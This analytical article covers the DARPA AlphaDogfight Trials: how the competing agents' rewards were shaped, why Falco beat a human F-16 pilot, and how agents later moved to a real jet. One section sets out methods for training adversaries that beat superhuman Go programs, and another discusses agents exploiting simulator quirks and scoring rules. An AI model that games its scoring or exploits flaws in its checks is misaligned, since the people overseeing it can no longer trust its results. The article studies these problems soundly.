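| AlphaMav0 (APL) | The score and a series of increasingly hard tasks | How to fly and which tactics to use |

Falco and AlphaMav0 could arguably be ranked in either order by how much pilots' knowledge went into them. DeMay and colleagues stress that AlphaMav0 trained "without human input", but APL's staff presumably watched it fly and adjusted its training, as Heron did with Falco.

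Even the scripted agents' crude rules required a lot of judgment. APL's simpler agents sort situations into a few cases by distance and angle, and each case has a fixed command. For example, if the opponent is more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees off the nose, the agent flies straight at it at full speed. A programmer adjusted each command by hand until it worked acceptably. DeMay and colleagues say that simple fighter maneuvers inspired some of these rules.

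Pilots' knowledge could also reach the learning agents through these opponents, which the teams used for practice. An agent that practices against a pilot's rule has to learn to beat that rule, even if nobody tells it what the rule is.

### What people did for Falco

Even Heron's simple reward, based mainly on Falco's aim and its distance from the target, was a light form of reward shaping. APL's simulator counts only damage, so rewarding an agent for pointing in roughly the right direction already gives it some guidance on how to fight.

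Heron also chose the order in which its agents learned, wanting them to handle the aircraft expertly before they learned to recognize opportunities. In his interview with Overt Defense, Darcey compared this to basketball, where a player may know that he should drive to the basket and finish with his right hand but lack the body control to do it. Flight students likewise earn their wings before they learn to dogfight. Heron also had two virtual-reality cockpits in its office, which Darcey said it used for "helping training these agents", so people probably flew against the agents or at least alongside them.

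The most direct use of outside expertise was in Heron's reviews of its agents' flights. Heron replayed the flights in a viewing tool and held debriefs with a subcontractor, BGI LLC, to "identify performance issues", Host reported. BGI specializes in debriefing and describes a project of its own to replace labor-intensive, subjective assessments of aircrews with automatic measurements that an instructor can use in a debrief.

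The effect of these reviews on Falco is unknown. They may have helped Heron address Falco's tendency to hit the hard deck, which was a priority to fix before the final, but Heron hardly needed an expert for that because the simulator records every crash as a loss. A reviewer is more useful for finding faults that the result doesn't show, such as when the agent wins only because its opponent made a mistake.

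A student who is told in a debrief that he turned too early can try to turn later on the next flight. To correct a fault like this in Falco, the developers have to change the reward, add a new opponent or give the agent more practice from a certain starting position, then train it and see whether the fault is gone. BGI's advice could therefore have had a large effect on Falco without adding any rules to it.

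### Lockheed's three policies and selector

Lockheed's team put much more pilot knowledge into PHANG-MAN, and Pope and colleagues published the formulas. The agent has three low-level policies, each of which can fly a whole fight, sending commands to the aircraft 50 times a second. A fourth policy, the selector, selects one of the three ten times a second based on the current situation.

- **Control zone.** This policy tries to get behind the opponent and stay there. Fighter pilots use the term for a region behind an aircraft's tail, about 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000 feet, from which the aircraft in front can do nothing to dislodge its pursuer.
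- **Aggressive shooter.** It attacks from any direction, including head-on, and earns more for shots at closer range. It takes the shots that do the most damage, even if they leave it open to a counterattack.
- **Conservative shooter.** It also attacks from any direction but earns about the same for a shot over most of the range. It tries to keep its gun on the opponent even if each second does little damage, and it works harder than the aggressive shooter to avoid being hit from far away.

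Fighter pilots helped design the reward for the control-zone policy. Experts, including a former pilot and an Air Force officer, also watched a few recorded fights by the low-level policies, and the team revised the rewards in response. For example, between the preliminary event and the final, the team began penalizing the control-zone policy for getting too close to an opponent from behind, since a pursuer that does this can overshoot and end up in front.

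The team trained the three policies separately and froze them before training the selector. Otherwise, the selector would have been learning when to use policies that kept changing. The team could also add another low-level policy if it found a weakness. An opponent that caused many crashes, for instance, was a sign that the agent needed a policy better at flying low.

None of the three policies was best in every situation. The aggressive shooter did better from head-on starts, and the control-zone policy did better when neither side had an advantage. Pope and colleagues found that the selector won at least as often against each opponent as the best single policy, and considerably more often against many of them. People had supplied the policies' styles, but the agent learned when to use each one, and it used them in different proportions against an opponent that moved at random than against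 a copy of itself.

### Two of the rewards

The control-zone policy gets a reward for its position relative to the opponent. Let θ be the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, and φ the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent, both written as fractions of 180 degrees. If the agent is directly behind its opponent and pointing at it, both are 0. The reward is

*r* = (θ − 2) × *S* − θ + 1, where *S* = 1 / (1 + e^(−18(φ − ½))).

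*S* rises smoothly from close to 0 when the agent is well behind the opponent to close to 1 when it is well in front. When the agent is well behind, the reward is about 1 − θ, which is 1 for pointing straight at the opponent and 0.5 for pointing 90 degrees away. When the agent is well in front, the θ terms cancel and the reward is about −1, wherever the agent is pointing.

By this term alone, an agent that meets its opponent head-on with perfect aim does as badly as one that is fleeing with the opponent on its tail. A pilot has good reason to dislike both positions, but under APL's damage rule only the first agent is scoring. Instead of this term, the two shooters have a penalty that depends only on how far the nose points away from the opponent, so they get no extra reward for attacking from behind.

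All four policies also earn a reward for a good shot. It applies when the agent's nose is within 1 degree of the opponent's center, and below 1,950 feet its size is

*r* = β / (1 + e^(−(*d* − 1000)/50)),

where *d* is the distance in feet and β sets how much a shot is worth. For the selector, β is 5. The fraction falls steeply at around 1,000 feet, as these values calculated from the formula show. At 2,000 feet a companion formula applies, which cuts the reward off at long range.

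| Distance (ft) | Damage per second under APL's rule | Share of the full reward for a shot |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,200 | 0.72 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 900 | 0.84 | 12% |
| 800 | 0.88 | 2% |
| 600 | 0.96 | less than 0.1% |

As the agent closes in, its shots do more damage but earn a smaller reward. The matching penalty for being in the opponent's line of fire doesn't drop until the range closes to about 400 feet. At 800 feet in a head-on pass, the selector gains about 0.09 per step for its own shot and loses about 5 for its opponent's, so it gets a higher reward by breaking off.

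### Did the extra advice help?

The team tested some of its advice by changing the selector's reward. Agent 10 got a reward only for having the opponent in its sights and a penalty only for being in the opponent's. Agents 11a and 11b had the same three low-level policies, but their selectors also got small penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying too low. Each agent fought three opponents 100 times. The table gives wins minus losses.

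| Opponent | Agent 10 | Agent 11a | Agent 11b |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of PHANG-MAN | 43 | 46 | 47 |
| Conservative shooter alone | 12 | 36 | 43 |
| Aggressive shooter alone | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Total | 91 | 119 | 126 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from fights against the conservative shooter. Agent 10 didn't lose many more of these than the other agents did, but it drew 36, while the others drew 18 and 21. This is roughly what one would expect if the extra penalty for poor aim helped. The conservative shooter is good at evading, so agents seldom get into position to fire at it. An agent that learns only from gun positions therefore gets little guidance on how to reach one, while an agent with the extra penalty scores better every time it turns toward its opponent. The penalty for flying low can't explain much of the difference, because agent 10 lost only three of its 300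 fights by hitting the hard deck.

The agents differed in how their practice fights began as well as in their selectors' rewards. Half of each agent's practice fights began with one aircraft already in the other's sights. For agent 10, another 25% began from random positions and 25% from positions like those used in the trials. For agents 11a and 11b, those shares were 10% and 40%. The test fights also began from positions like those in the trials, so agents 11a and 11b had practiced more for the test.

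The gaps of 28 and 35 could also partly reflect luck. If the fights are independent, the difference between two such totals has a standard deviation of about 19, so the gaps are suggestive but not conclusive. Each version also came from a single training run. Another version, 9a, rose from 116 to 134 after one more day of training and became 9b, the agent the team sent to the final.

Results from four earlier versions somewhat strengthen the case for the extra terms. Agents 7, 8, 9a and 9b had the same extra terms as agents 11a and 11b but started their practice fights from agent 10's mix of positions. They scored between 98 and 134, all above agent 10's 91, even though their control-zone policy had trained for three weeks, one week less than agent 10's. The lowest-scoring agent beat agent 10 by only 7, so the benefit may be small.

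The test also covers only the selector. All the agents tested used low-level policies that had learned from heavily shaped rewards, so the test can't show how PHANG-MAN would have done without pilots' advice. The selector may have done better without one piece of that advice. In agents 1 to 6, it got a penalty whenever it was not directly behind its opponent, which is close to what a flight school teaches. These agents scored between 52 and 95. From agent 7 on, the team dropped that penalty and, in every agent except agent 10, used the penalty for poor aim instead. Those agents scored between 98 and 134. But the team also added a third low-level policy with agent 7, which may explain the higher scores.

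### When shaping gets in the way

APL warned that reward shaping can encourage unintended behavior and hide better solutions. One kind of shaping avoids this. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that extra rewards can't change which policy is best if they depend only on changes in some measure of the agent's position, with future values discounted in the usual way. An agent that gains a point for moving behind its opponent then loses it when it leaves, so it can't add up points by repeating the move. Lockheed's position and gun rewards lack this guarantee because they reward the agent at every step for where it is.

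PHANG-MAN's loss to Falco in the final seems to be an example of what APL warned about. Pope and colleagues report that their agent scored 7% more shots than Falco, but from farther away, so each did less damage on average. In the head-on passes, PHANG-MAN seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet to set up the next one, while Falco kept attacking. PHANG-MAN usually didn't survive the first exchange, though Falco often had little health left afterward.

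Pope and colleagues instead suspect the extra health they gave both aircraft while training the shooters. They set it at ten times the normal level because fights otherwise ended so soon after the first hit that the agents got little practice at shooting. An agent that can survive many exchanges has good reason to prepare for the next one. The agent also couldn't see how much health its opponent had left and earned nothing extra for finishing it off, so it gave away fights it had nearly won.

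That is a reasonable explanation, but the reward for a shot would push the agent the same way. That reward has lost 98% of its value at 800 feet, where the agent seemed to turn away. The selector could have learned to ignore a low-level policy shaped by bad advice, but its own reward had the same cutoff, so it barely favored a policy that kept shooting. Both explanations could be right. Retraining the agent with normal health, and separately with the cutoff moved to 500 feet, would help to tell them apart.

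Heron's lighter reward let Falco find the head-on attack. Darcey said that a human pilot would not fly those passes, so a team that had asked pilots how to win would probably not have included them. This supports APL's point that expert advice can hide a good solution. But Lockheed's shooters could also attack head-on, because the team had left the preference for attacking from behind out of their rewards. The amount of advice may have mattered less than whether it matched the scoring.

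### What the teams could do without

The claim that these agents learned to dogfight without expertise elicited from pilots is largely right about maneuvering. TacAir-Soar's developers had to find out how pilots carry out an intercept and why, whereas Falco and AlphaMav0 learned to attack without anyone explaining how. Even Lockheed's pilots mostly helped to describe positions worth reaching, and the agent learned for itself which control movements would get it there. Pilots find this part of the skill hardest to put into words, so a team gains most by not having to ask about it.

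The teams needed someone to decide what counts as winning. APL's staff decided how much damage a shot does, how low an aircraft may fly and what happens when time runs out. Self-play can't supply these rules, because it needs a score to distinguish good fights from bad ones. TacAir-Soar's developers also had to set a standard for their agent, and they decided that it should fight like a person.

The evidence that expert review improved the agents is weaker. Both finalists had people watch recorded fights and look for faults, but neither team trained a second agent without these reviews for comparison. Some faults, such as crashes and repeated losses to one opponent, can be found from the results alone. Whether other behavior counts as a fault depends on what the reviewer thinks the agent should be trying to achieve in the fight.

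Pilots prefer to attack from behind partly because they want to survive, and in a head-on pass the opponent can shoot back. APL's scoring counted a win with almost no health left the same as a win without being hit, and either way the agent started the next fight undamaged. An instructor would probably mark Falco's head-on attack as a serious error, but Heron's league kept it because it won. Pope and colleagues argue that PHANG-MAN would suit real missions where "self-preservation is paramount". Their team came second, so the argument favors their own agent, but it is reasonable. Some of the advice that lost PHANG-MAN points may have been sound for a real fight.

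## What the 5–0 result shows and what it does not

The simulator's scoring rules helped Falco beat PHANG-MAN and also applied when Falco fought a human pilot, so they account for part of the 5–0 result. The size of their effect depends on how the fights went, what each side could see, and what risks each side took.

### Three days in August

The final ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day, the eight teams' agents fought five opponents that APL had built. On the second day, they fought one another in matches of up to 20 fights, from starting positions that ranged from good to bad. The top four advanced to a knockout round on the third day, in which every fight started on even terms. DeMay and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, Heron beat Aurora by 17 to 2, and Heron then beat Lockheed by 16 to 4.

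Against other agents, Falco scored 213 kills and was killed 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. Falco won 93% of the fights that ended in a kill. In the final against Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, it won 80% of such fights, so PHANG-MAN was a harder opponent than most.

### Banger's five fights

Banger, a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, was a strong opponent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, and Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) describes the school that runs it as highly selective. He and Falco fought five times from even starts at different altitudes, and the match took about ten minutes.

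Falco won the early fights quickly, with accurate shots at the merge. Banger mostly flew the standard F-16 game plan, which is to get through the first pass and maneuver for a shot from behind. In The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020), former F-16 pilot C.W. Lemoine points out that Banger didn't try a head-on shot even when he had the chance. After four losses, Banger said that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working."

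He changed his approach for the fifth fight, swinging away from Falco and using hard turns to open up distance, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. This got him past the first few merges. He then took the fight down to the hard deck, and Bell thought he was trying to make Falco crash, as Heron's agents often had in earlier trials. Falco didn't crash. The two aircraft ended up circling at 9 g, each trying to bring its nose around faster, and Falco won again.

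Five wins out of five is fairly good evidence that Falco was the better fighter in this simulator. If the two had been evenly matched, Falco would have swept the match about once in 32 tries. But an agent that wins only 70% of such fights would still sweep one match in six, so the score alone doesn't show how much better Falco was. The shot count suggests a wide margin. Falco had 15 valid gun opportunities and Banger had none, according to Commander Price in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*.

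Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. Pope and colleagues write that it took aggressive shots head-on and from the side, and exploited mistakes by the pilot that gave up the control zone. Lockheed and Heron had trained their agents quite differently, so the result against Banger probably didn't depend on anything peculiar to Heron's method. It could still have depended on the simulator, since both agents had trained in it and it gave them the same advantages.

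### Information and reaction time

The agents had perfect information about the opponent, and APL tried to give the human pilot, Banger, the same information through his virtual-reality headset. The display showed the range to the opponent, how fast the gap was closing, the angle between the two aircraft, both sides' remaining health, and an enlarged figure of the opponent. Banger knew some things that no pilot in a real dogfight would know, but he had to read them off a display while flying.

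Perfect information matters more for applying the result to real combat. A real aircraft has to locate its opponent with sensors that make errors and sometimes lose the target. Price expected that giving an agent data this good in a real fight would be a large job and "still a bit in the future." DeMay and colleagues also list perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials.

Banger said the agent could adjust "on a nanosecond level," while he had to observe a change, rethink his plan, decide, and then move the stick. "Nanosecond" is an exaggeration, since Falco issued new commands about every tenth of a second, but a person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something he sees. If two jets are closing at 1,250 feet per second, the gap shrinks by about 125 feet between Falco's commands, and by about 310 feet before a person can start to respond.

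Fast reactions can't be the whole explanation, though, because PHANG-MAN sent commands five times as often as Falco and lost to it 16–4. Falco had to do something closer to planning than to reflexes. Because it updated its commands less often, Bell said, it had to predict its own path for the next three seconds to keep the opponent inside the cone.

### Gunnery without a gun

Mock, who commentated on the trials for DARPA, credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability." Price explains that the head-on shot is hard for a person because, when two jets approach each other at normal speeds, the pilot has only about three seconds in which the gun could hit. In that time he has to line up with the target's path, judge the range, aim far enough ahead of the target, decide whether to fire, and avoid a collision. Price considered it a low-probability shot even for pilots willing to try it.

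The simulator made the shot easier. Bullets take time to arrive, so a real gunner usually has to lead the target, aiming where it will be. The simulator's cone required no lead and no trigger pull, and it could fire without limit, whereas a real F-16 carries ammunition for only about five seconds of firing. These simplifications applied to Banger too, but he gained less from them because he had spent years learning to do what the cone did automatically, while an agent would have had to learn it from scratch.

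Falco flew precisely, at least in the simulator, but the match doesn't show how often its shots would have hit with a real gun. The uncertainty is greatest for the quick kills at the merge, which decided most of the match.

### The chair and the headset

Banger sat in an ordinary chair with replica controls. This helped him in one way, because he didn't feel the forces of hard turns. Price once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, a machine that spins pilots to train them for these forces, and says he then went home and took a nap. A pilot turning that hard has to tense his legs and abdomen and control his breathing to stay conscious. The long turning contest in the fifth fight would probably have gone worse for Banger in a real jet.

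The pilot in the simulator chair also lacked cues that pilots rely on in flight. Lemoine says fighter pilots don't practice these maneuvers in simulators because simulators leave out the noise, the forces and the full field of view. He thought a keen player of flight-simulator games might well do better in one than a working pilot. Price's remarks weaken this argument a little. He says pilots get less feedback from modern jets, in which a computer sits between the stick and the control surfaces, and have to keep checking their instruments anyway.

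It is hard to say which effect was larger. The missing sensations could have hurt Banger in all five fights, while the missing strain helped him mainly in the last one.

### The missing 500-foot bubble

In training, Air Force pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take a gunshot at an angle of more than 135 degrees, measured from the target's tail. At 0 degrees the shooter is directly behind the target, and at 180 degrees the two aircraft are nose to nose. Together, these rules prevent attacks like Falco's, which sometimes brought it within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

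The distance rule is also useful in war, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft from too close may fly into the wreckage and lose his engine. The simulator had no debris, and Pope and colleagues don't list collision among the ways a fight could end.

A simple calculation shows how much damage the separation rule would have kept Falco from doing. Suppose two jets close at 1,250 feet per second, each pointing exactly at the other, and then turn away at 9 g. The table shows how much of a full pass's damage each has done by the time it turns, and how far apart their centers are as they pass.

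| Distance at which they turn away (ft) | Share of the damage done | Gap if both turn away (ft) | Gap if only one turns (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 46 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 185 | 93 |
| 1,500 | 36% | 417 | 209 |
| 2,000 | 16% | 742 | 371 |
| 2,500 | 4% | 1,159 | 580 |

If both aircraft turn in opposite directions, they have to start turning when they are about 1,640 feet apart to keep 500 feet of separation, and each inflicts only 30% of the possible damage. A pilot who can't count on his opponent to turn has to break off at about 2,300 feet, after inflicting 7%. Real jets need more room because a turn takes time to build up. So even without the limit on gun angles, the separation rule would have removed most of the value of a head-on attack.

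Javorsek said that these were limits "they were violating routinely." Aviation Week takes "they" to mean both aircraft. In the longer quotation in The Aviationist, he adds that the agents were capitalizing on the limits, so he may have meant only the agents. When two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other, both are inside the bubble, whoever caused it. But Banger can hardly have broken the gun-angle rule as Falco did, since he never got a valid shot at any angle.

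Javorsek didn't regard this as cheating. He wanted agents to explore tactics that the Air Force won't let its pilots try because of the risk.

### How training rules become habits

Banger didn't have to follow the training rules in the simulator, but he argued that years of following them had shaped how he flew. He said he might not be comfortable putting his aircraft where it could hit something or taking a head-on shot, and that the agent would exploit this. Price makes the same point about Navy pilots. They can't practice head-on shots, so most of them don't think of taking one as they approach the merge.

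This explanation fits the match well. PHANG-MAN shot back in the head-on passes, and Falco often came out of them with little health left. Banger didn't shoot back, so Falco took no damage during the most dangerous part of its attack. A pilot in the habit of shooting back head-on might have damaged Falco and won a fight or two, though he would have needed to aim about as well as it did.

Habits explain less of the loss in the fifth fight, because by then Banger had stopped flying the usual plan, and he still never got a shot. But he was improvising after only four short fights, against an agent with the equivalent of about 30 years' flying experience, so the fight was a weak test of how well a properly prepared pilot could do.

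When a pilot like Banger gives up a head-on shot to avoid a collision, he protects himself and an expensive aircraft, and he may be right to do so in war too. Banger suggested leaving such shots to uncrewed aircraft, saying that if he had an autonomous system with him in combat, he "would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy."

### What impressed a Navy commander

Price, who led the F/A-18 squadron VFA-154, advised fellow aviators not to get too caught up in the contest's artificial rules. He was impressed by Falco's energy management and its ability to keep turning at the aircraft's limit, as well as by its gunnery.

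A pilot has to use part of his attention to avoid turning too hard and losing speed, or too gently and losing position. Price thought an agent could keep track of this easily and would rarely waste speed or altitude. Every dogfight calls for this skill, whatever the scoring rule, and Falco needed it in the fifth fight after its early attacks failed. That makes the fifth fight better evidence of general dogfighting ability than the four quick kills.

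Price also gives a reason not to dismiss the quick kills. In a real fight, the pilot's goal at the merge is to shoot first. Navy pilots in training often keep fighting after both have taken shots, and some come to the debrief proud of their gun footage and learn that the other pilot had hit them first. So Falco's habit of shooting as early as possible is closer to what instructors want than it first appears. Price was confident that an agent with the same data could also take a valid missile shot faster than he could.

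This was one officer's opinion after watching the match, and he says he is not an engineer. But he had no obvious reason to overpraise a program that might one day replace pilots, and he named specific skills that others can look for in the recording.

### A possible quirk of the simulator

Javorsek was more cautious about the result than some headline writers were. The day after the match, the news site Verdict quoted him as saying the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered. He also said there had been some peculiar behavior in the fights.

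Simulator artifacts are a separate concern from the damage rule. APL chose that rule deliberately, and anyone can read it and see why it favors head-on attacks. An artifact would be an error in the simulator that nobody knew about, such as one that lets a maneuver work in JSBSim when it would fail in a real F-16. An agent that has practiced so much in one simulator has had many chances to find such errors, and its training would reward it for using them.

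Falco stayed within the F-16's limits, including its g limit, and JSBSim is widely used and generally considered accurate, which reduces the concern. But a model can have the right g limits and still be wrong about how the aircraft behaves close to them, where Falco spent much of its time. A good way to check is to fly the agent in a different simulator or a real jet, and ACE later flew agents in a real jet.

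### The gamer who shot Falco down

Five months after the trials, a video-game player named Sungho, known as "Ace," shot Falco down. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021) describes this as the first time a human pilot had done so. Lemoine had organized a charity dogfighting tournament in the flight-simulator game Digital Combat Simulator and promised the winner a match against Falco.

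Sungho fought Falco five times in January 2021. He lost the first several fights and finished with one kill. Heron congratulated him and said he had adapted and learned in real time, which its agent could not yet do. The company was pleased that Falco "did not totally fall apart" as he refined his approach, and joked that a best of seven would have been interesting.

The kill fits Lemoine's view that a gamer might do better than a working pilot, because Sungho had plenty of simulator practice and no reason to have picked up the Air Force's training rules. But one win in five is too close to none in five to show that he was better than Banger. Overt Defense also doesn't report the damage rule or what information Sungho had, so the two matches may not have been flown under the same conditions.

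The way Falco won matters more than the score. Falco did not learn during the trials, but Banger did, and he lasted longer each round. A tactic that beats a fixed agent is likely to keep working until the developers retrain the agent. DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try, which would have been a much harder test than five fights against one man.

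### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A long record of wins can be badly misleading, as research on the board game Go shows. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat it more than 97% of the time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

They did this by training a new agent, the adversary, in repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It was trained only to find positions that KataGo handled badly. The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, and training it took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. This method worked mainly when KataGo wasn't looking ahead. After the researchers blocked it, a second adversary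 learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. This worked in 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

These adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but even amateurs easily beat the adversaries, as in rock-paper-scissors. Human experts also learned to use the ring attack against KataGo without a computer's help.

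*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each. For the first, KataGo's developer had already started some of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary found a new attack and KataGo learned to stop it. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type was at fault.

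| Defense | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from typical attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from typical attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and the new adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. Most successful attacks were variations on the ring, which a person can learn to stop after hearing it explained once. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only opponents like itself may never encounter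 the positions it misjudges.

Falco might be better protected because its league contained 102 agents with different rewards and networks. Tseng and colleagues think training against a varied population is promising, though they did not test it. Their nine-round experiment gives reason for doubt, since a program that had learned to beat a series of attackers still lost to a new one. Go is very different from dogfighting, but Adam Gleave and other researchers had earlier found similar attacks on simulated humanoids that learned by self-play to compete physically, a task somewhat closer to flying.

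Sungho was an excellent player who won once, so his kill is not an example of this kind of weakness, which lets the Go adversaries win most of their games despite playing poorly. To find out whether Falco has such a weakness, researchers would have to train an adversary against a frozen copy of it or search for situations it handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search method, MADRID, that needs no training and does not depend on how the agent works. Published accounts of the trials don't mention either kind of test.

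Neither Banger nor Sungho had anything like the access that KataGo's attackers had. But The Aviationist warns that an enemy might recover and study such an agent if a drone carrying it were lost over enemy territory. The enemy could then run the agent as many times as they liked, which is all the access Wang and colleagues needed to beat KataGo.

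## Moving the agents into a real jet and making them keep the rules

A maneuver that works only because of an error in the simulator will fail in the air, so flying the agents in a real jet was a good test of Javorsek's worry about digital artefacts. It also made mistakes far more dangerous. In the simulator, Falco could come within 100 feet of a collision and start the next fight undamaged. Over California, the agent's aircraft would carry two people and the opponent's at least one, so the ACE teams needed agents that kept the training rules.

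### Skipping the small aircraft

DARPA had planned to use small aircraft and then the L-39 before trying an F-16. In 2021, Johns Hopkins APL expected live dogfights between subscale aircraft later that year, and L-39 flights with an agent in late 2023 and 2024. APL also put algorithms from the simulator onto its own small aircraft to reduce the risk of trying them on a large one. The simulated fights were already getting harder in February 2021, when the teams flew two friendly F-16s against one enemy and had a missile for longer range as well as a gun.

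The program then skipped the planned subscale dogfights because the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base had a more suitable aircraft. Ryan Hefron, the Air Force officer who was managing ACE by then, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that going straight to a full-size jet saved a year or more.

The jet was the X-62A, also known as VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight-controls engineer for the jet, explains in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that agents send it commands as they would to a simulated model of it. Johns Hopkins APL wrote the program that connects each developer's agent to the jet, and says no agent can fly the X-62A without it.

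### Twenty-one flights

Agents first flew the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights, which ACE shared with the laboratory's own program for combat beyond visual range. Engineers could switch from one program's agent to the other's in minutes. The ACE agents came from APL, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021. The agents' opponents and the weapons were still simulated.

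After more flights in April 2023, the jet spent two weeks that September dogfighting an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), gives a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but Defense News and The War Zone both count them through September 2023.

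The agents began with defensive fights, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen of the Test Pilot School said the aircraft "got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour." That figure is most likely the jets' closing speed, with each flying at about 600 miles an hour. At 2,000 feet apart, they would have been just over a second from collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the X-62A itself flew at Mach 2, which is hard to believe, since fighters turn hard at far lower speeds.

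Even so, 2,000 feet is much more separation than in the near-collisions of 2020. Under the trials' damage rule, an aircraft that stays at least 2,000 feet away in a head-on pass can do only 16% of the damage of a full pass, so the attack that won Falco most of its fights against Banger would have been of very little use here.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. DARPA and the Air Force disclosed the fights in April 2024, about seven months after they took place. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials would not give the wins and losses, citing "national security reasons." Hefron said the point was to show that the agents could be tested safely, and that asking who won missed much of that.

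He has a point, but without a score outsiders cannot tell how well the agents fought. The developers have published only hints. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI says it expected an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90% of offensive fights, and to die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones, before the agent was ready for live flight. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told The War Zone that its fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements, but that figure means little unless we know the opponents and the conditions. The simulated matches of 2020 are still better public evidence of how agents do against human pilots.

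### Why a policy can fail outside its simulator

A policy learns what each command does in the simulator where it trained. If the real jet responds a little differently, the policy still gives the commands that worked in training.

If the nose is swinging at 10 degrees a second and a command to stop it takes effect a tenth of a second later than it did in the simulator, the nose goes 1 degree too far. That is enough to move an opponent from the center of the trials' gun cone to its edge. The agent's correction also arrives late, and the nose may start to swing back and forth across the target. Errors also build on one another, because each command changes the situation the agent sees next. After a few seconds the agent may be in a position it rarely met in training and has learned little about how to handle. In the simulator, rounding differences of about a millionth changed who won some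 of PHANG-MAN's fights, and the differences between a simulator and a jet are much larger.

In the December flights, Hefron's team found no major problems but did find "some differences" from the simulated results. Defense One reports that differences remained the following September. To catch as many of them as possible on the ground, Shield AI tested its agents first in simulation, then connected to real aircraft hardware, and finally in flight. Testing with the hardware can reveal a delay or a mismatched signal, but not an error in the simulator's model of the air.

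Those errors show up when engineers compare a flight with what the simulator predicted. They can then correct the simulated aircraft, retrain the agent, or both. AFRL says flight data helped improve both the vehicle models and the algorithms. Quick changes mattered because each test window lasted only weeks. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that engineers could upload changes while the jet waited to take off, and that the crew could switch between versions of the same agent in the air.

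In early flights, pilots told Shield AI that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, a fault that a kill count might have missed. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to range. For example, a pilot might close at no more than 100 feet per second at 2,000 feet and 50 at 1,000, so that he has time to aim and does not fly past his target. The engineers built the rule into training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because Lockheed had made a similar change to PHANG-MAN after pilots watched it overshoot.

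Shield AI ran millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of improving opponents, but its agent still flew an approach that pilots could see was wrong in the air. That expertise came from pilots, which complicates the idea that agents learn to dogfight without them.

Have Remy, a later project on the X-62A, tried to make agents less dependent on any single simulator. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin through 2025 on agents that evade missiles, training them in simplified, randomized simulations. For example, if the delay in the controls varies between practice runs, an agent cannot rely on a maneuver that works with only one delay. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the hope was for the real world to fall within the range covered in training. However, an agent prepared for many slightly different jets may not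 get the most out of the one it flies.

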